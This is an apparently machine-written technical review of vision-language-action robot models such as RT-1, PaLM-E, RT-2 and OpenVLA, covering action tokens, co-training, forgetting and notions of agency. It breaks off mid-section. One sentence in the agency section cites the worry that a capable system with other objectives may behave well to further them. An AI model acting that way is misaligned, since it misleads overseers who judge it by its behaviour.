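# Vision-language-action models: adding robot control data to language model training

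## Robot policies, language models and what is meant by agency

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs commands for a robot's motors. Engineers build one by further training a vision-language model (VLM) on recordings of robots carrying out tasks. A VLM is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Google introduced the name VLA with its RT-2 model in July 2023. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works on this method and closely related ones from December 2022 to October 2026.

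VLAs are of practical interest because robot recordings are scarce. The datasets that roboticists have traditionally used are several orders of magnitude smaller than those used to train language models, so builders of VLAs hope that knowledge from the web will carry over to physical control. VLAs are also of theoretical interest because, in principle, little more than extra training data is needed to turn a model that predicts text into a controller that acts on the world.

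### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of those steps:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training runs the network over existing text and adjusts its weights to raise the probability it assigns to the token that came next. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss at a given position is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of 1/2, and 5.5 if it gave 1/256. To write text, a program picks a token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

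An encoder network cuts an image into patches or reduces it to a grid of features, then turns each piece into the same kind of vector that represents words. The language model processes the image and word vectors in a single sequence. *From Code to Action* (2025) writes the resulting VLM as p(output text | image, input text), with the same product over output tokens as before. The network conditions its predictions on the image and does not have to predict the image itself.

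### From recorded movement to a policy

Roboticists call the controller a policy, which is a function from the robot's observations and instruction to its next actions. Policies are trained on trajectories, each of which is a recording of one attempt at a task. At each time step, a trajectory typically includes the images from one or more cameras, the instruction, the joint state (the angles of the arm's joints and how far the gripper is open) and the action the robot then took.

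RT-1, which Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *RT-1*, built for a wheeled robot with one arm, gives an idea of what an action looks like. It consists of eleven values: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the base, and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and ending the attempt. The team divided the range of each value into 256 equal bins, so that a command became a short row of whole numbers, or action tokens. The robot received a new command three times a second. (RT-1 itself used only images and the instruction as input, without the joint state.)

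Imitation training, also called behaviour cloning, fits a policy to such recordings. *π0.5* (2025), which describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, gives the usual objective, here in words:

max E[ log π(action | observation, instruction) ]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over the recorded steps, and training adjusts the network weights to make this average as large as possible. In recent models the "action" is usually an action chunk, a short run of future actions predicted at once. The policy scores well if it gives high probability to what the demonstrator did, whether or not the can ended up in the drawer.

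This objective has the same form as the language-model objective, with the image and instruction in place of the preceding text and action tokens in place of the next word. The two formulas coincide because maximising a logarithm is the same as minimising its negative. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) applies this equivalence directly. Its network, Gato, received text, image patches, joint readings, button presses and motor commands as one flat sequence of tokens, and was trained with a single loss, which a mask set to zero everywhere except on text and actions. Models that output continuous movements instead of tokens need a different loss, but they too learn to reproduce recorded actions.

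### Where the analogy with text weakens

A wrong motor command moves the robot's arm and so changes the next camera image, whereas a wrong word in a caption doesn't change the photograph. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how such mistakes can compound. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visited, and mistakes don't affect later inputs, it would make about Tε mistakes in a task of T steps. But after one mistake the policy faces views that the demonstrations never contained, errs more often there, and can make as many as T²ε mistakes. With an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes can rise from 0.1 to as many as 10. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learner's policy, has the expert label the situations it reaches with the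 correct actions, and trains again on the enlarged dataset.

Feedback of this kind also occurs in language models, because a model generating text takes its own earlier output as input. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses text generation and robot imitation in one framework. It shows that, for a deterministic expert, with the logarithmic loss and one set of weights for all time steps, the penalty for long tasks grows linearly instead of quadratically, and it vanishes if the total reward at stake does not grow with the length of the task. The result also requires that the policy class contain the expert.

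This result does not carry over to physical movement, because a continuous command, unlike a choice of word, almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for smooth, deterministic imitators the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. On a simulated system that they designed to be hard, sending no commands ended up closer to the expert's path than any of the learned policies. Action chunks reduced the drift, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. Real arms do far better than these worst-case bounds, but staying on course for a hundred steps still requires some means of correction, which accuracy at each step does not guarantee.

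### Fine-tuning and co-training

Engineers can train a pretrained model on robot data in two ways. In fine-tuning, they continue training on the robot data alone. In co-training, they mix robot trajectories with other data, usually web images and text, so that the model continues to train on its old task while it learns the new one.

Gato's published data mixture illustrates the difference between training on mixed data and fine-tuning on robot data alone, although Gato trained on all its data together from the start and did not begin as a finished language model. Each training batch held 512 sequences. On average, about 75 were text or images with text, and about 437 came from control tasks, mostly games and simulated bodies. Only 7 of the control sequences came from a real robot arm. In fine-tuning on the arm alone, all 512 sequences would have been recordings from the arm.

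The shares are chosen and need not be proportional to the size of the datasets. The real-arm recordings made up 980 million of the 1.5 trillion control tokens, so sampling in proportion to size would have included one real-arm sequence about every three batches. At the share Reed and colleagues chose, the model trained on the arm data about seven times over, but on only about 2% of the largest simulated dataset. Any claim that co-training preserved or improved an ability therefore applies to a particular training mix.

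### Three systems of 2022

Google's SayCan used a language model to choose among skills that a robot already had, before anyone had trained a large VLM to output motor commands. The robot in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) had 551 skills, such as "pick up the sponge", each with a short description. Given an instruction like "I spilled my drink, can you help?", the language model scored how likely each description was as the next step. A separate value function, trained by reinforcement learning, used the current camera view to estimate how likely each skill was to succeed. The system multiplied the two numbers, carried out the skill with the highest product, added it to the prompt and repeated this until "done" scored highest.

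On 101 instructions, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time in a mock kitchen, compared with 81% and 60% in a real one. Without the value functions, correct plans fell to 67%. A policy that received whole instructions directly, without a language model to break them into steps, completed none of them. But the language model had learned nothing about movement, and the planner might never detect that a skill had failed. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that generating the movements themselves was the bigger bottleneck for many tasks.

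Gato was a single network of 1.2 billion parameters that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real arm. It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. But there was little evidence that its training on text and images helped with control. Reed and colleagues held out four tasks and tested a smaller version pretrained only on text and images. This pretraining helped in a navigation game with natural-looking scenes, made no difference to balancing a pole on a cart and harmed performance on a simulated assembly task. No kind of pretraining helped in a boxing game.

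RT-1 instead combined a small network with a great deal of real robot data. Its 35 million parameters were few enough to compute a command within a tenth of a second, and it trained on about 130,000 episodes collected from 13 robots over 17 months. Lee (2026) reports in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that human workers remotely steered the robots through every one of those tasks, which included picking up objects and opening drawers. Brohan and colleagues report success on 97% of the instructions that RT-1 had trained on and 76% of 21 new ones. The new instructions recombined familiar objects and verbs, so this generalisation is modest.

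Data from a different robot body, or embodiment, also helped. Adding 209,000 grasping episodes from a Kuka industrial arm to RT-1's training data raised its success at picking objects out of a bin from 22% to 39%, but lowered its success on its original tasks by two percentage points. RT-1 trained only on the Kuka episodes scored 0%.

### Three senses of agency

Agency, in the broad sense, means choosing actions for their effects and adjusting them when circumstances change. It comes in degrees. The word covers at least three properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

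One meaning of agency is **adaptive behaviour**: the system acts as if it were pursuing an outcome, even when disturbed. For example, if someone slides a can to the left while the gripper is descending, an adaptive arm follows the can instead of closing on empty air. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) takes this view, and more readily ascribes agency to systems that adapt robustly across many environments to achieve coherent goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter criterion: roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose a technician crosses two wires, so that the command for "left" moves the arm right. A policy copied from a fixed set of recordings has no obvious way to adjust, and retraining it on the same recordings would produce the same policy. It might still follow the moved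 can, because each new image shows the can's current position. Whether such a policy adapts therefore depends largely on how unusual the disturbance is and whether the recordings show demonstrators recovering from similar ones.

A network has a **goal representation** if one of its internal states stands for an outcome and causally steers action towards it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) lists something similar among its three conditions for agency: an "outcome model", the capacity to represent how actions relate to outcomes. To test for a goal representation in a robot told to "pick up the can", researchers can alter the internal state and see whether the arm goes for something else. Finding information about the can in the network would not be enough, since the instruction is part of the input and is bound to leave traces.

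*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that either watching behaviour or probing internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. That worry seems fair for goal-directedness in general, but experiments can still test narrower claims, such as whether changing one activation sends the gripper to the other cup. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a safety reason for examining internal states: as systems become more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good objectives, because a system with other objectives may behave well to further them.

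**Selection by results** is a fact about a system's history. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not. Reinforcement learning responds to the effects of outputs, so the systems it produces exploit how their outputs affect later inputs. *RL²-VLA* (2026) gives both objectives for VLAs. Supervised learning maximises the likelihood of recorded actions, while reinforcement learning maximises the expected sum of rewards.

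Plain imitation training does not meet Butlin's criterion for agency, though the distinction is somewhat less clear in practice. RT-1's training set contained only successful episodes, and Gato's control data came from reinforcement-learning agents, filtered to episodes with at least 80% of the expert's return. Results therefore shaped these policies indirectly, by determining which episodes they copied. This selection is weak because it keeps or discards whole episodes and never tests the new policy's own attempts.

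Evidence for one of these properties is not necessarily evidence for the others. A policy could follow a sliding can by something like reflex, without any internal representation of the can being in the drawer. A network trained only to copy might come to represent goals because that helps it predict what a purposeful demonstrator will do next.

Adding action data may not move a predictor along any of the three, though there is an obvious reason to expect it would. Ahn and colleagues point out that language models do not observe the consequences of their outputs on any physical process, and a robot trajectory records such consequences as a sequence of image, command and next image. But the imitation objective scores only the command. Gato's loss left the images out, and most VLAs, according to Kadam and Parsa, receive only the current time step as input, so the network cannot compare the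 present view with an earlier one. In principle, it could reach a low loss on such data without any model of what its commands do.

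## PaLM-E and RT-2: robot data enters a language model

By the end of 2022, Google had a language model that could choose a robot's next step but could not see the room (SayCan), and a controller that could see and move but used only a small network (RT-1). Two projects in 2023 combined these abilities. PaLM-E, published in March, fed a robot's sensor readings into a large language model, which still output text. RT-2, published in July, trained models of this kind to output motor commands, which made it the first VLA.

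### Sensor readings among the words

Before a language model computes anything else, it replaces each token with a vector from a lookup table. Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PaLM-E*, kept the table of Google's language model PaLM, which has 256,000 entries, and added encoder networks that turn other inputs into vectors of the same length. Each position i in the input then holds one of two things:

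xᵢ = γ(wᵢ), if position i holds a word token wᵢ

xᵢ = φ(O)ᵢ, if position i belongs to an observation O

Here γ is the lookup table and φ is an encoder. One observation usually fills several positions. A question such as "What happened between image 1 and image 2?" becomes a single sequence, with each picture's vectors placed where the sentence mentions that picture. The rest of the language model needs no new parts.

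PaLM-E tests several encoders. The simplest takes a list of numbers describing the objects in a scene, such as their positions, sizes and colours, and passes it through a small network. For camera images, PaLM-E uses a vision transformer already trained to classify pictures, followed by a learned map that changes the number of entries in each output vector. Another encoder, OSRT, separates a scene into objects and gives each its own group of vectors. The model can then refer to "object 3" in its answer, which helps if two blocks on the table have the same colour.

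The training loss covers only the text of the answer. Driess and colleagues either updated the whole network or froze the language model and trained only the encoders. When the language model is frozen, the encoders have to learn to produce vectors that an unchanged PaLM can use.

### Why PaLM-E wrote plans

When a user says "I spilled my drink, can you bring me something to clean it up?", PaLM-E outputs a series of steps in English: find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user. Driess and colleagues assumed that the robot already had policies for a small set of short skills, and these policies produced the movements. In the kitchen experiments, RT-1 carried out the steps. In the tabletop experiments, where a robot pushed blocks, PaLM-E generated a new sub-goal once a second, and a smaller policy turned it into five movements a second.

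The PaLM-E paper gives two advantages of text output: the model can build on the steps it has already written, and it can draw directly on what it learned from text. According to Lee, there was also a practical reason: Google's robots had too little onboard computing power for a model of this size, so PaLM-E ran in the cloud and a second, smaller model translated its English into movement.

In the kitchen, the prompt contained the instruction, the steps taken so far and the current camera image. PaLM-E generated the next step, the robot attempted it, and the program queried the model again with a new image until it output "terminate". Unlike SayCan's language model, PaLM-E took images as input and had no value function filtering its output. It therefore had to learn which skills the robot had from its prompt and its training examples. For this task, those examples were 2,912 sequences from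 SayCan runs.

PaLM-E could revise a plan because it could see the scene. In a blog post also titled *PaLM-E*, Driess and Florence (2023) describe a case where a person puts a bag of chips back in the drawer after the robot has taken it out, and the model adjusts its plan. This is adaptive behaviour in the sense defined earlier, though only at the level of whole steps. The kitchen evidence for it consists of demonstrations without a success rate.

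PaLM-E's robot data therefore consisted of written plans and question-answer pairs about robot scenes, and did not train the model to produce motor commands.

### What the other data did for the robot tasks

Robot data made up 8.9% of PaLM-E's training mixture. A little over half was WebLI, a collection of images with text from the web, and most of the rest was captions and questions about pictures. Plain text, from Wikipedia, made up 0.5%.

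The clearest evidence that the mixture helped comes from a simulated task in which the model had to plan how to grasp and stack blocks. Driess and colleagues gave it only 320 examples of each kind of plan. A model trained on this task alone succeeded on 31% of the grasping plans and 33% of the stacking plans. The same architecture, with the same pretrained parts and the same examples, reached 74% and 75% when it was also trained on the full mixture.

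With plentiful data, the benefit nearly disappeared. When trained on 96,000 scenes from the same simulator, the specialist reached 96% and 93%, and the generalist 98% and 95%. The web data and the other robots' data had therefore made up for a shortage of examples. A better description of the scene could also make up for this shortage. With the few examples, the object-by-object encoder scored 83% and 76% without any large-scale outside data.

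Language pretraining helped the model plan for more objects than its encoder had trained with. The training scenes had three to five blocks, and both a pretrained language model and an untrained one learned to plan for them, with success rates between 95% and 98%. On scenes with eight blocks, the untrained model fell to 25% on grasping and 7% on stacking, while PaLM, which was pretrained only on text and whose weights were frozen, scored 91% and 89%.

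Mixing data helped on most of the robot tasks but not all, and some results are harder to interpret. On the block-pushing tabletop, with ten demonstrations per task, success on one task rose from 20% to 70%. But the model that scored 20% had both trained on a single robot's data and started from random weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of mixing from that of pretraining. In the kitchen, the team asked the model whether a skill was possible in the current scene and whether the last skill had succeeded. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With the language model frozen, the full mixture raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87 on the first question and left it at 0.91 on the second.

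### Language lost at 12 and at 562 billion parameters

Training on the mixture also changed PaLM's abilities with text. Driess and colleagues trained PaLM-E in three sizes and compared each with the PaLM model it was built on, using 21 text benchmarks. Seventeen test understanding, and four require the model to generate an answer.

| PaLM-E parameters | Generation, before and after | Change | Understanding, before and after | Change |
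|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 32.4 → 4.1 | −87.3% | 64.7 → 55.0 | −15.0% |
| 84 billion | 47.8 → 18.4 | −61.6% | 72.3 → 69.2 | −4.3% |
| 562 billion | 53.8 → 51.7 | −3.8% | 78.2 → 78.5 | +0.4% |

This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. The smallest model answered 10% of one set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 49% for PaLM. Scores on language understanding tests fell less, perhaps partly because many of those tests are multiple choice, so even guessing earns a fair score.

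The largest model lost a little factual recall. Its scores on all three sets of factual questions fell, by about 7% taken together, but the overall average fell less because the model improved on the fourth test, which asks for the last word of a passage. The difference between the sizes is still very large, and it seems to depend on the language model, since the 84- and 562-billion-parameter versions used vision encoders of the same size.

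The 87% loss cannot be attributed to the robot data alone. More than nine-tenths of the mixture had nothing to do with robots, and very little of it was plain text, so any language model trained this way might lose some of its ability to write. Driess and colleagues do not report results for a model trained without the robot data, which would separate the two causes. Freezing the language model avoided the loss entirely but cut success on the block-pushing task from 80% to 20%. Later researchers measured forgetting in models trained directly on motor commands.

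### Turning a movement into text

Lee describes the idea behind RT-2 as deleting the smaller model and training the large one to control the robot directly. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started from two existing VLMs. One was PaLI-X, a Google model for questions about images, in versions with 5 and 55 billion parameters. The other was the 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E. They added no new parameters to either, so motor commands had to fit into the text these models already produced.

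The first step was to describe a command as eight values. Three say how far to move the gripper along the x, y and z axes, three say how far to rotate it, one sets how far the gripper opens, and one says whether to continue or end the attempt. (The movements of the wheeled base, which RT-1 also controlled, are absent.)

For the continuous values, the team kept the 256 equal bins that Brohan and colleagues had used for RT-1. For a value a between a lower and an upper bound, the bin number is

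bin = ⌊256 × (a − low) / (high − low)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and a value at the upper bound goes into bin 255. To turn a bin number back into a movement, a program can take the middle of the bin:

a ≈ low + (bin + ½) × (high − low) / 256

PyTorch's *UniformActionTokenizer*, a software tool for this style of encoding, uses the second rule, with an error of at most half a bin's width.

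Next, each bin needed a token. PaLI-X already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so bin 91 became the token "91". PaLM-E did not, so RT-2 overwrote its 256 least used tokens. These were rare word fragments, and the model had to learn their new meanings from the robot data. In both cases, the eight tokens, separated by spaces, form the answer to a written question about what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction.

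Training then proceeds as for any other text. The loss treats the 256 bins as unrelated labels. If the demonstrator's command fell in bin 128, the loss penalizes probability assigned to bin 129 as much as probability assigned to bin 5, although bin 129 would move the arm almost the same way as bin 128.

When a prompt asks for an action, RT-2 also restricts its output at inference time to valid action tokens, because a VLM might otherwise answer with a sentence, which a motor cannot execute. The whole vocabulary stays available for ordinary questions about images. As a side effect of the restriction, RT-2 cannot respond to a request for an action with a clarifying question or a written refusal, only with a command, which may be a command to stop.

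### Decoding one command by hand

In Google's announcement, also titled *RT-2*, Chebotar and Yu (2023) give "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217" as an example of an action string. The example in the research paper lacks the last number, although the format described there has eight fields. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a paper on a dataset pooled from many laboratories, repeats the shorter version.

Decoding requires the bounds of each value, which the RT-2 paper does not give. Bounds from *policy specs.pbtxt*, a settings file for an RT-1 policy, can stand in for them. They are −2 to 2 for movement along each axis, about −1.571 to 1.571 radians (−90° to 90°) for rotation, and −1 to 1 for the gripper. Under these bounds, a movement bin is 4/256 = 0.015625 wide, so the number 91 decodes to −2 + 91.5 × 0.015625 = −0.570. The whole string decodes as follows:

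| Field | Number | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or end | 1 | continue (presumably) |
| Move along x | 128 | +0.008 |
| Move along y | 91 | −0.570 |
| Move along z | 241 | +1.773 |
| Rotate about x | 5 | −86.1° |
| Rotate about y | 101 | −18.6° |
| Rotate about z | 127 | −0.4° |
| Gripper | 217 | +0.70 |

The settings file labels the gripper value "closedness", so +0.70 would mean mostly closed if RT-2 kept that convention.

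These values are displacements from the gripper's current position. Brohan and colleagues define the fields as "positional and rotational displacement". The TensorFlow software library's catalogue entry for the public RT-1 data also describes the recorded commands as displacements, and lists the gripper's actual position separately, among the observations. Lee's popular account instead treats the values as target coordinates, so that the gripper would travel to the point x = 128, y = 91, z = 241. A program that sends the same displacement twice moves the arm twice, which would not happen with a target position. A policy that outputs displacements also has to infer the gripper's current position from the camera image.

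The settings file gives no unit. If the unit is the metre, the example string represents a movement of 1.77 metres in one step, far more than such an arm could manage in a fraction of a second. The string probably only illustrates the format. The paper's main figure and the announcement show five outputs beside actual robot scenes. All the movement and rotation numbers in these outputs lie between 106 and 145, close to the middle of the range, where displacements are near zero. In one scene, the model has chosen a rock as an improvised hammer, and its output begins "1 129 138 122". On the same assumptions, that is a movement of about 2, 16 and −9 centimetres, which is plausible for a single step towards an object on a table.

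### Training on web and robot data together

RT-2's robot data was essentially RT-1's recordings from an office kitchen, which covered seven skills, such as picking up an object, moving one object near another or opening a drawer. Brohan and colleagues mixed these recordings with the VLMs' original image and text training data. They call this form of co-training co-fine-tuning. Robot data made up about 50% of the mixture for the RT-2 versions built on PaLI-X and 66% for the version built on PaLM-E, compared with 8.9% in PaLM-E's own training mixture.

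### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

The team ran about 6,000 trials on real robots. One set used more than 200 instructions from the training data but varied the placement of objects, the time of day and the robot's position. Another used more than 280 tasks with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or surroundings, such as a kitchen sink or an office desk with monitors. A third tested what the team calls emergent skills, the ability to follow instructions that depend on concepts absent from the robot data.

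The RT-2 paper compares the model with RT-1 and three other systems, all using the same robot data. R3M and VC-1 start from image encoders pretrained on large visual datasets. MOO uses a VLM to mark the target object with a coloured pixel, and a small policy then controls the robot. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Policy | Seen tasks | Unseen conditions | Emergent skills |
|---|---|---|---|
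| R3M | 45 | 12 | not tested |
| VC-1 | 63 | 10 | 11 |
| MOO | 75 | 35 | not tested |
| RT-1 | 92 | 32 | 17 |
| RT-2 from PaLI-X, 55 billion | 91 | 62 | 60 |
| RT-2 from PaLM-E, 12 billion | 93 | 62 | 40 |

On familiar tasks, RT-2 did no better than RT-1, even with a model more than a thousand times larger. When something in the scene was new, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often. The weak results of R3M and VC-1 suggest that pretrained vision alone is not enough, and MOO's result suggests that having a VLM point out the right object is not enough either. RT-2 still had trouble in settings very unlike its training kitchen. At the office desk, its two versions succeeded on 35% and 33% of trials, compared with 14% for RT-1.

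The PaLM-E version may have had an advantage because, as Brohan and colleagues note, its earlier training included robot images that may resemble the test scenes, though no motor commands. The PaLI-X version reached the same average without robot images in its earlier training.

### Instructions that the robot data could not explain

To test the emergent skills, the team ran four policies one after another in identical conditions and repeated each instruction five times. The instructions fell into three groups. The first involved symbols, such as moving a can near the number 3 or pushing it onto a picture of a heart. The second required reasoning, such as moving a banana to "the sum of two plus one", finding a healthy snack or following an instruction in Spanish. The third involved recognising people in photographs.

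The PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded on 82% of the symbol tasks, 46% of the reasoning tasks and 53% of the tasks with people, compared with 16%, 16% and 20% for RT-1. The smaller PaLM-E version scored higher on arithmetic, at 35% against 25% for the PaLI-X version. The RT-2 paper attributes this to what PaLM-E had learned in pretraining. Both versions used the same robot data, so the choice of backbone affected which instructions the robot could follow.

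In the best-known of these tests, which is also one of the weaker ones, researchers placed a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg and told the robot to move the can to one of them. RT-2's reported success rate was 53%, or 8 of 15 trials (five attempts at each of three instructions). A robot that moved the can perfectly but picked a photograph at random would average 5 successes. The symbol tests are much more convincing. When the targets were the letters X and Y and the number 3, RT-2 succeeded on 93% of trials, or 14 of 15, and RT-1 on 27%, or 4 of 15.

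The team also trained the PaLM-E version for a few hundred more steps on examples with an added "Plan" line, so that it wrote a short plan before each command. Given the instruction "I'm hungry", this model would first write that it would pick a chocolate bar and then output the action tokens. It was also the model that chose a rock as a hammer. One network now handles both the planning that PaLM-E did in writing and the movement that the controller produced. Brohan and colleagues report only examples and no success rate, so it is unclear how much the plan helped.

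### Pretraining, fine-tuning and co-training compared

RT-2 differs from RT-1 in size, pretraining and data mixture, and the team ran a further comparison to separate their effects. All figures are average success rates in unseen conditions.

In the RT-2 paper, a 5-billion-parameter PaLI-X model trained from random weights succeeded on 9% of trials, well below the much smaller RT-1. The 55-billion-parameter model was not trained this way. Fine-tuning the pretrained 5-billion-parameter model on robot data alone gave 42%, and co-training it gave 44%. At 55 billion parameters, fine-tuning gave 52% and co-training 63%.

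Pretraining therefore accounts for most of the gain, and a large network helps little without it. The larger model also did better, even though the smaller one trained for more than three times as many steps in the co-training runs.

The evidence for co-training is weaker. At 55 billion parameters, co-training matched or beat fine-tuning in all six test conditions. At 5 billion, it raised the average success rate by only two points. Success with the easier unfamiliar objects rose from 24% to 60%, but success with the harder unfamiliar backgrounds fell from 50% to 29%. The robot attempted each instruction between one and five times, so a two-point difference could easily be chance.

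Brohan and colleagues say co-training helps because it keeps the model from forgetting concepts it learned from the web. That fits the result for the large model, but they inferred it from the robot's success and did not test RT-2 on language or image benchmarks afterwards. Chebotar and Yu's statement that RT-2 retained its "web-scale capabilities" is based on the same kind of evidence. A model could keep enough knowledge to find a picture of a heart and still lose much of its ability to write, as the smallest PaLM-E had.

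### No new motions, and one to three commands a second

RT-2 learned no new physical skills from the web, and its movements were still limited to those in the kitchen recordings. The team found that it did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding, using tools and grasping objects by a particular part, such as the handle.

*Speaking robot*, a Google announcement for general readers, seems to contradict this when it states that RT-2 has an idea of how to throw away trash although it has "never been trained to take that action". Both accounts can be true. Picking up an object and placing it in a receptacle were among the seven skills in the robot data. The web data supplied the knowledge that an empty chip bag is trash, and perhaps that trash belongs in a bin.

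Speed was the other limit. The largest model was too big for a computer on the robot, so it ran on several of Google's AI chips in the cloud and sent between one and three commands a second over the network. The 5-billion-parameter version sent about five a second. At one command a second, an object that starts to slide can move for most of a second before the arm responds. Dividing each value into bins slows the model further, because it has to generate eight tokens in turn for a single small movement. Kadam and Parsa note that this encoding works poorly for fast, dexterous tasks. From 2024, VLAs that generate continuous movements avoided much of this delay.

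### Choosing among learned movements

RT-2 changed researchers' minds by showing that concepts from the web could select and direct movements learned from robots. Lee reports that Karol Hausman, a member of the RT-2 team, told an interviewer in 2026 that the Taylor Swift test was the moment it "clicked" that the approach could work. No robot recording contained Swift. The model had to connect her name to a face, the face to a location in the camera image, and the location to a suitable movement. RT-2 suggested that a limited set of movements might be enough for a much wider range of instructions, whereas engineers could reasonably have expected until then to need robot recordings for every new object or concept.

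The test is much less informative about goals. "Move an object near another object" was one of the seven skills in the training data, so RT-2 might use its web knowledge only to identify the part of the image the instruction refers to, and then produce the kind of movement that demonstrators made towards such a place. Or it might represent the can being next to the photograph as a goal. The can reaches the photograph in either case. Altering the network's internal states or disturbing the task in unfamiliar ways could help to distinguish the two explanations, but Brohan and colleagues report no such tests. The signal that ends an attempt doesn't show which explanation is right, since a network can learn to give it whenever the image resembles the last frame of a demonstration.

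One set of failures fits the simpler explanation slightly better. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter version on the tabletop block-pushing data, then tested it with household objects on a real table. It could push an unfamiliar ketchup bottle to a blue cube. When told to push a pen, it moved to the pen correctly and pushed, but the pen rolled off the table. It also failed with a banana, because the arm made contact far from the banana's centre of mass. The model had identified the right objects but treated them like the blocks in its training data. However, a system that did represent the goal, but lacked information about how pens roll, might have failed in the same way.

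## OpenVLA and π0: open models and continuous movement

Few researchers outside Google could build on RT-2 because Google had not released it. The model was also slow, and even the smaller version sent only about five commands a second. Late in 2023, laboratories around the world pooled their robot recordings, and a team from several universities and companies used them to train an open VLA, OpenVLA. Physical Intelligence, a company that Lee reports five roboticists left Google to co-found, did most of the work on speed. Its first model, π0, controlled robots at up to 50 commands a second.

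### A million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot

*Open X-Embodiment* combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones. To train one model on this data, the team kept one camera view from each dataset and converted each action to seven numbers for the gripper, much as in RT-2.

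This format standardizes the data only loosely. The team scaled each dataset's values separately and did not align the coordinate axes, and a number could be a position, a displacement or a speed, depending on the source. So the same seven numbers can make two robots move quite differently. The model presumably has to infer from the camera image which convention applies.

The team retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine of the robot arms and called the results RT-1-X and RT-2-X. Laboratories with little data of their own gained the most. On five small datasets, RT-1-X's average success rate was 50% higher than that of the laboratories' own policies. But its 35 million parameters were too few for the larger datasets. On Google's robot, success on familiar tasks fell from 92% with RT-1 to 73% with RT-1-X, while the 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X reached 91%.

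The best evidence that skills transferred between robots comes from tasks that appear in Bridge, a dataset collected on a different arm, the WidowX, but not in the Google robot's recordings. On the Google robot, RT-2 succeeded on 27.3% of these tasks and RT-2-X on 75.8%. Without Bridge in its training data, RT-2-X scored 42.8%. Adding data from other robots did not improve results with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%.

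Results from RT-2-X weaken the evidence for co-training that RT-2 had seemed to provide. A 5-billion-parameter RT-2-X co-trained with web data scored 44.4% on the transferred skills and 52% in unfamiliar conditions. When fine-tuned on robot data alone, it scored 48.7% and 47%. The team suggests that more varied robot data had made the web data less necessary.

### OpenVLA

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter VLA with public weights and training code. Its backbone combines the language model Llama 2 with two image encoders, one better at recognising what is in a picture and the other at capturing fine spatial detail. The team trained the model on about 970,000 trajectories from the Open X-Embodiment collection, using only those that showed single-arm robots filmed by an external camera.

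OpenVLA uses the same action tokens as RT-2 but changes how the bins are spaced. RT-2's 256 bins covered the whole range of each value in the data, so a few extreme movements could make every bin coarser. OpenVLA spaces its bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles. It was trained on its data 27 times over, whereas language models usually train on their text once or twice. Success on real robots kept rising until the model correctly predicted more than 95% of the action tokens in its training data.

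Over 29 tasks on two robots, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, which is almost eight times its size. OpenVLA led on the WidowX arm, and the two were about level on Google's robot. OpenVLA was also trained on nearly three times as many trajectories and on cleaner data, so the result doesn't show that model size is unimportant. RT-2-X remained better at instructions that involved objects and concepts from the web. The *OpenVLA* paper attributes this to RT-2-X's larger web pretraining and to its co-training on web and robot data, whereas OpenVLA was fine-tuned on robot data alone.

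Users could adapt OpenVLA to a new robot arm without full fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, which trained only 1.4% as many parameters, gave a 68.2% success rate, compared with 69.7% for full fine-tuning. But small policies trained from scratch matched or beat OpenVLA on narrow tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, and produced smoother movements. OpenVLA did better in scenes with several objects, where the robot had to act on the one named in the instruction.

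### Why binned tokens failed at fast work

OpenVLA never fit DROID, a large and varied dataset recorded at 15 commands a second, and the team removed it for the last third of training. The *OpenVLA* paper suggests that either the model or DROID's share of the training mixture was too small. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor fit to the action tokens.

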